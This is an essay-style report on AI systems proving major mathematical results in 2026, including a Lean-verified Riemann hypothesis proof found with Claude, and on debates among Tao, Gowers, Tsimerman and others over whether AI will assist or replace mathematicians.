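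About 42% of the results in OpenAI's papers came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results. Almost all came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, so people chose the problems and the model did nearly all the work of finding proofs.

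One of the exceptions was a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which OpenAI said had not come from its standard procedure. Its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much less familiar. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods do, unless P = NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told her husband Scott Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the text. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that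 apparently almost none of the proofs were yet understood by any human.

### The Riemann hypothesis in five stages

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

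The position of the zeros limits how irregularly the primes can be spaced. OpenAI's October paper proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x⁷ᐟ⁸, or 10²¹ when x is 10²⁴. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference is at most roughly the square root of x, or 10¹² for the same x.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anybody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, Williams reported.

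Proof generation, one of Tao's five stages, was a collaboration. According to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge had been fascinated by the problem all his life, and his expertise played a major role in repeated attempts with Claude to get closer to a proof. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Most of OpenAI's October results had needed only a simple prompt, so the hardest problem of the year was also one of those where a mathematician did the most to steer the AI.

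Software did almost all of the verification. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib. Volunteers put it in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they never accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check with Claude Code and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

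AI also helped to check a rival proof, a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Ravi Vakil announced it hours after Alpöge's. About ninety people, helped by coding agents, worked on a public project to translate the draft into Lean. They found 293 false statements, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

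Explaining the proof was much harder. Claude's attempts to write a readable version of Alpöge's proof ran to over 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish them. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, as quoted by McBurnett from The Register. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000.

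Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page guide to the original proof. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers can therefore follow the overall argument but must still rely on Lean for the central steps. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account, which also lists the steps it does not prove. AI did most of the writing in these projects, but by the end of November it had not produced a complete explanation that people could follow.

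The Lean and Mathlib communities quickly accepted the proof, declaring "full confidence" in it. Acceptance in Tao's sense, which includes using the result in new work, had barely begun. But within ten days the startup Axiom had extended the method to zeta functions for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. A company that works with AI provers may be able to build on a proof before mathematicians have absorbed it.

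Canonicalization had hardly started either. Sernau's version is a first step, because the main ideas are easier to find in a proof 200 times shorter. But shortening the code does not by itself supply the natural definitions or the right level of generality. Alpöge expects massive simplification and thinks the length of the argument is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

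## Whether AI will assist mathematicians or replace them

### Tao's forecasts

Alpöge guided Claude through much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude outpaced him near the end. Both people who expect AI to remain a copilot and people who expect it to replace mathematicians can therefore cite the proof as evidence. Terence Tao, whose forecasts go back more than a decade, is the best-known defender of the copilot view.

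In 2014, on a panel of prizewinners, Tao predicted that mathematicians might one day work in teams of hundreds and that software would check their papers, returning an error when it couldn't follow a step. His predictions drew more incredulity than another panellist's remark that he thought we were living in a simulation, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). In 2023 Tao forecast that the AI of 2026, properly used, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research, and in 2024 he told Scientific American that AI would become a copilot. Both forecasts held up and were, if anything, too modest, since OpenAI's model proved the whole theorem from a single prompt for most of its October results.

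In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that teams of people and AI "will dominate mathematics for a lot longer", the Ukrainian news site Hvylya reported. He said AI has breadth because it can try thousands of approaches and never overlooks an obscure technique, but it can't build on partial progress as two mathematicians do when they trade half-formed ideas and keep what works. In his climbing analogy, AI could not jump to a handhold, stay there, pull others up and jump again. Tao declined to say when AI working alone would produce most new mathematics, because that would take breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. He accepted that within a decade AI might do much of what mathematics students now spend their time on, but he expected researchers to move on to harder problems, as they did after calculators arrived.

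Recent proofs have undermined Tao's handhold argument. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as the work of some ten thousand software agents over 88 hours. To produce its 166 pages, AI had to establish intermediate results and continue from them. But the agents followed a strategy that grew out of a human research programme, and Alpöge's expertise mattered in the Riemann proof, so Tao's forecast about teams has held up better than the reason he gave for it. The forecast is also hard to refute because it has no end date. Tao did mention 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was far too cautious.

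### What mathematics is for

In an August essay, Tao also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any forecast. He asks readers to assume, whether or not they believe or like it, that AI will soon do a reasonable fraction of research-level tasks, and then to consider what mathematicians are trying to achieve. His list includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and creating works of lasting beauty. These goals used to advance together. Somebody who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, which attracted students, who wrote textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore use the number of problems solved as a rough measure of progress toward the other goals. Tao thinks AI will break this connection because companies have strong incentives to maximize the number of problems solved.

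In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston replaced the question of what mathematicians accomplish with the question of how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the controversy over the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem showed that mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

Thurston had learned the difference from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of powerful theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and within a few years most other mathematicians had left the field. He didn't think they had run out of questions. He had given them proofs without enough of the thinking behind them, and in his next subject he put much more effort into teaching people his way of thinking. AI can now have the same effect on a larger scale. After OpenAI's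 October release, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said the company had "annihilated" his field of research, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

Several writers use this view to argue that humans will have a lasting role in mathematics. They say that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, that proofs are only a proxy for it, that somebody must choose what is worth knowing, and that a community must accept a result, a step nobody can automate. Each of these claims could mean either that AI cannot do the work or only that people will still want to do it.

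People have to understand a theorem for themselves, but somebody else can discover it and explain it to them, which is how students learn nearly all the mathematics they know. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that, according to mathematicians, chatbots sometimes explain papers better than the authors do. The need to understand mathematics for oneself guarantees people a place as learners, but not as researchers. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) makes a stronger claim, that writing up an argument oneself is an irreplaceable step towards understanding it. If so, people who want a deep understanding will have to keep writing mathematics, though AI could still have proved the same theorems first.

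If proofs are a proxy, a count of AI proofs is a poor measure of progress, but AI might also learn to produce what they are a proxy for. Sanderson (2026), who makes mathematical videos, suggests in *If math is more than proof* rewarding "motivated explanations", which answer the question "how would you think of that?" Such an explanation can start from a wrong idea and repair it, and it introduces a definition only after the reader can see the problem it solves. Sanderson adds that there will never be a Lean for such explanations. Training is harder when no program can grade the results exactly, but AI companies have already trained models on looser rewards, so this obstacle is probably not permanent. Tao's "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample looks like a model of what people can still contribute, but Weinreich points out that it reported thoughts Tao had got from an AI.

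Choosing what is worth knowing involves predicting which problems will be fruitful, which AI could learn from the history of mathematics, and deciding what we care about. A doctor may know far better than a patient which treatment will work, but the patient still decides which risks to accept. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that people would choose the problems "for a while", but he seems to have been talking about prediction. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), a defence of human intellectual agency, grants that its case does not require curation or judgment to remain uniquely human. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh argues that people need research-level skills to steer AI, and that they can keep those skills only by doing research. This may be true of detailed supervision, but people could still choose the goals without those skills, as patients choose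 between treatments without medical degrees.

Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if no person can explain it, even if Lean has checked it. By that standard, the Riemann proof was still incomplete at the end of November. Mathematicians are free to adopt this rule about what they should value, but it doesn't limit what AI can do. Tao also says that many applications become feasible only after people have digested the underlying theory, and that AI depends on theories people have already digested because it trains on them. If AI could not advance unless people kept digesting new theory, people would be indispensable. Axiom's quick extension of the Riemann proof is early evidence that AI can advance without this help, at least for a step or two.

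So the argument from values gives good reasons to expect people will go on doing mathematics, but much weaker reasons to expect AI will need them to.

### Assistance as a passing stage

Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would first assist mathematicians and later replace them. In a 2000 article, he imagined a conversation between a mathematician and a computer two or three decades later. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) reproduces part of it. The mathematician asks whether every large enough set of whole numbers below N must contain three of the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The computer says yes, choose d = 0. After the mathematician rules that out, the computer suggests a useless induction and then constructs a helpful example. Gowers remarked that the computer was very helpful without doing anything particularly clever.

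Gowers expected three stages. Computers had started with boring calculations, they would become helpful and unthreatening assistants, and before the century was over they would prove theorems better than people. He expected the middle stage to be a golden age, and *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs*, an April 2026 paper on computer-assisted discovery, announced that it was beginning. In the last stage, mathematicians would be left to operate the machines and find uses for them, which he thought would hardly be pure mathematics as people knew it.

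In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post from July 2026, Gowers takes a similar view to his earlier one but thinks less time is left. He expects AI to surpass people at posing problems, building theories and formulating definitions as well as solving problems. He thinks this could happen within two or three years, but that mathematicians might be lucky and have quite a bit longer. Whenever somebody proposes a lasting role for people, he asks why AI wouldn't be able to fill it. He asks the same about his own proposal, that mathematicians could select the best of a vast amount of AI mathematics and write books about it. He replies that a later chatbot might ask about a reader's background and tastes and then write the ideal textbook for that reader.

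Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, told the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society that AI might be better than people at proving theorems within two years and at all aspects of mathematics within five, as Gamburd reports. In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, he predicted that AI would also propose conjectures and insightful definitions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), these beliefs have led him to shift his research towards AI safety and to stop taking graduate students, because he worries about preparing them for a career that may not exist.

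Tsimerman has also described what would happen if AI stopped short of that. He imagines an oracle that can settle any statement but can't make definitions. A mathematician with a new theory would ask it a thousand questions and learn in moments what used to take years of confusion to work out. People would still create the concepts, so the oracle would only be an assistant, but much of the work mathematicians now do would be gone.

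Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible and argues that creating concepts will remain human work. He contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula with roots solves equations of degree five, with Évariste Galois, who explained which equations have such formulas by studying the symmetries of their solutions. People have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman doubts that AI could make an advance like Galois's, because language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to a new concept, and because nobody can specify what error a model should be trained to reduce in order to discover calculus. The first reason is weak, because AI provers also learn from their own attempts. The second is better, although Newton and Leibniz developed calculus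 without being given such a measure.

Peter Sarnak, Tsimerman's former adviser, has proposed a test of whether AI can invent theories. He would give an AI the Ramanujan conjecture as Srinivasa Ramanujan stated it, with no outside data or theory, and ask whether it is true. The conjecture limits the size of certain whole numbers that come from an infinite product. Its proof in the 1970s relied on decades of work in algebraic geometry, so Sarnak expects the AI to fail. This would be a good test of invention, but it would not be a good way to predict whether mathematicians will keep their jobs. A person who had never read any mathematics would fail it too, and an AI in ordinary use has access to everything mathematicians have written.

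Christian Szegedy (2026) thinks all such lists of missing abilities soon go out of date. In his essay *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?*, dated 3 October, he says that sceptics who claim AI can't conjecture, theorize or explain are describing "last spring's models". He compares mathematicians to explorers who climb rocks in a jungle, and AI to early aeroplanes. The explorers say that planes can land on rocks but will never reach the mountains, which stand for the hardest problems. Szegedy calls this a static-thinking fallacy, because it ignores that the planes improve every few months.

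Szegedy doesn't expect people to stop doing mathematics. He compares it to rock climbing, and thinks more people may take it up once they can fly to a favourite rock and climb it with friends. This is close to what the argument from values implies. He and Tao mainly disagree about whether the rest of the world will still depend on mathematicians.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Overconfident predictions about AI and mathematics are almost as old as AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved simple theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, nearly thirty years late. A reasonable candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program settled in 1996,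 also nearly thirty years late.

More recent mistaken predictions have underestimated AI. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Kevin Buzzard promised to eat his hat if, within ten years, a computer "all by itself" proved the Riemann hypothesis or any open problem of interest to mainstream pure mathematicians. The Riemann hypothesis may not count against him, since Alpöge steered Claude, but AI settled the unit distance problem five years later. In May 2026 Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that his company's models could not produce hundred-page proofs, though he hoped they might soon produce ten-page ones. OpenAI released its 166-page proof less than four months later.

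This supports Szegedy's remark about last spring's models, but he has been overconfident too. He had expected a superhuman AI mathematician by June 2026, and in October he still called the planes "very primitive". Simon and Newell went wrong by extrapolating from easy theorems to important ones. Tsimerman's view is better supported for proofs, because AI already settles problems that defeated specialists. There is far less evidence to extrapolate from for definitions and theories, and a five-year forecast could fail in the same way as Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast.

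### Whether mathematicians should accept automation

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Since the objection is to how companies use AI in mathematics, someone who uses AI every day could endorse the statement. About 8,000 people had done so by late September, according to Weinreich.

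Weinreich wants mathematicians to refuse AI altogether. He thinks that a paper is evidence that its author has practised mathematics and fully understood something, and that AI papers destroy this evidence. In one experiment, the mathematician Ronnie Cheng gave an AI system called Danus a problem he had solved but not yet published. Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote the paper. Weinreich also thinks that mathematicians who work with AI companies share responsibility for dangerous technology. He objects to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funding First Proof, which tests their own models.

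Weinreich accuses both Tao and Tsimerman of determinism, the assumption that mathematicians will have to use AI to keep up. Departments could reserve posts for people who avoid it and give more weight to AI-free papers in promotions. Journals could grant co-ownership of a result to anybody who shows an authoritative understanding of it, even after publication. About 150 mathematicians wrote to him after he circulated a draft, and this led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of more than 100 launched on 9 September. It had about 700 members later that month.

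Mathematicians' refusal to use AI could preserve a human practice, because departments decide whom they hire, but it is much less likely to prevent automation. AI companies can prove theorems without any department's cooperation, and physicists or engineers who need a result have little reason to care whether its author used AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that "there is no button to opt out", though they respect those who choose not to use AI.

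They would change what the profession rewards instead. Mathematics has what they call an ownership culture, in which careers depend on publishing a result first. They want universities to judge people by their understanding, vision and ability to communicate, and to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring. They concede that AI may become better than people even at formulating questions, but they still expect society to need mathematicians as teachers and interpreters. They also note that donors have endowed some posts specifically for mathematics. These are reasons to think mathematicians will keep their jobs, but they don't show that mathematicians will still direct research.

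Gowers supports a similar change because he fears that mathematical culture could die out. He imagines that people stop spending years becoming experts because AI has removed the motive, and that after a decade or two the literature is far larger but no community understands it. To prevent this, he would give most of the credit for an AI proof to whoever digests and explains it, and little to the person who typed the prompt. He cares less about ownership itself, and points out that nobody minds that stars aren't named after astronomers.

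Some people at the AI companies also speak of shared achievement. Luong, who leads DeepMind's Superhuman Reasoning team, told Castelvecchi he hoped that "by 2030, AI and mathematicians can jointly win a Fields Medal". The next medals will be awarded that year. Under Gowers's rule, the mathematician could deserve the medal even if AI had found the whole proof, as long as it was the mathematician who made other people understand it.
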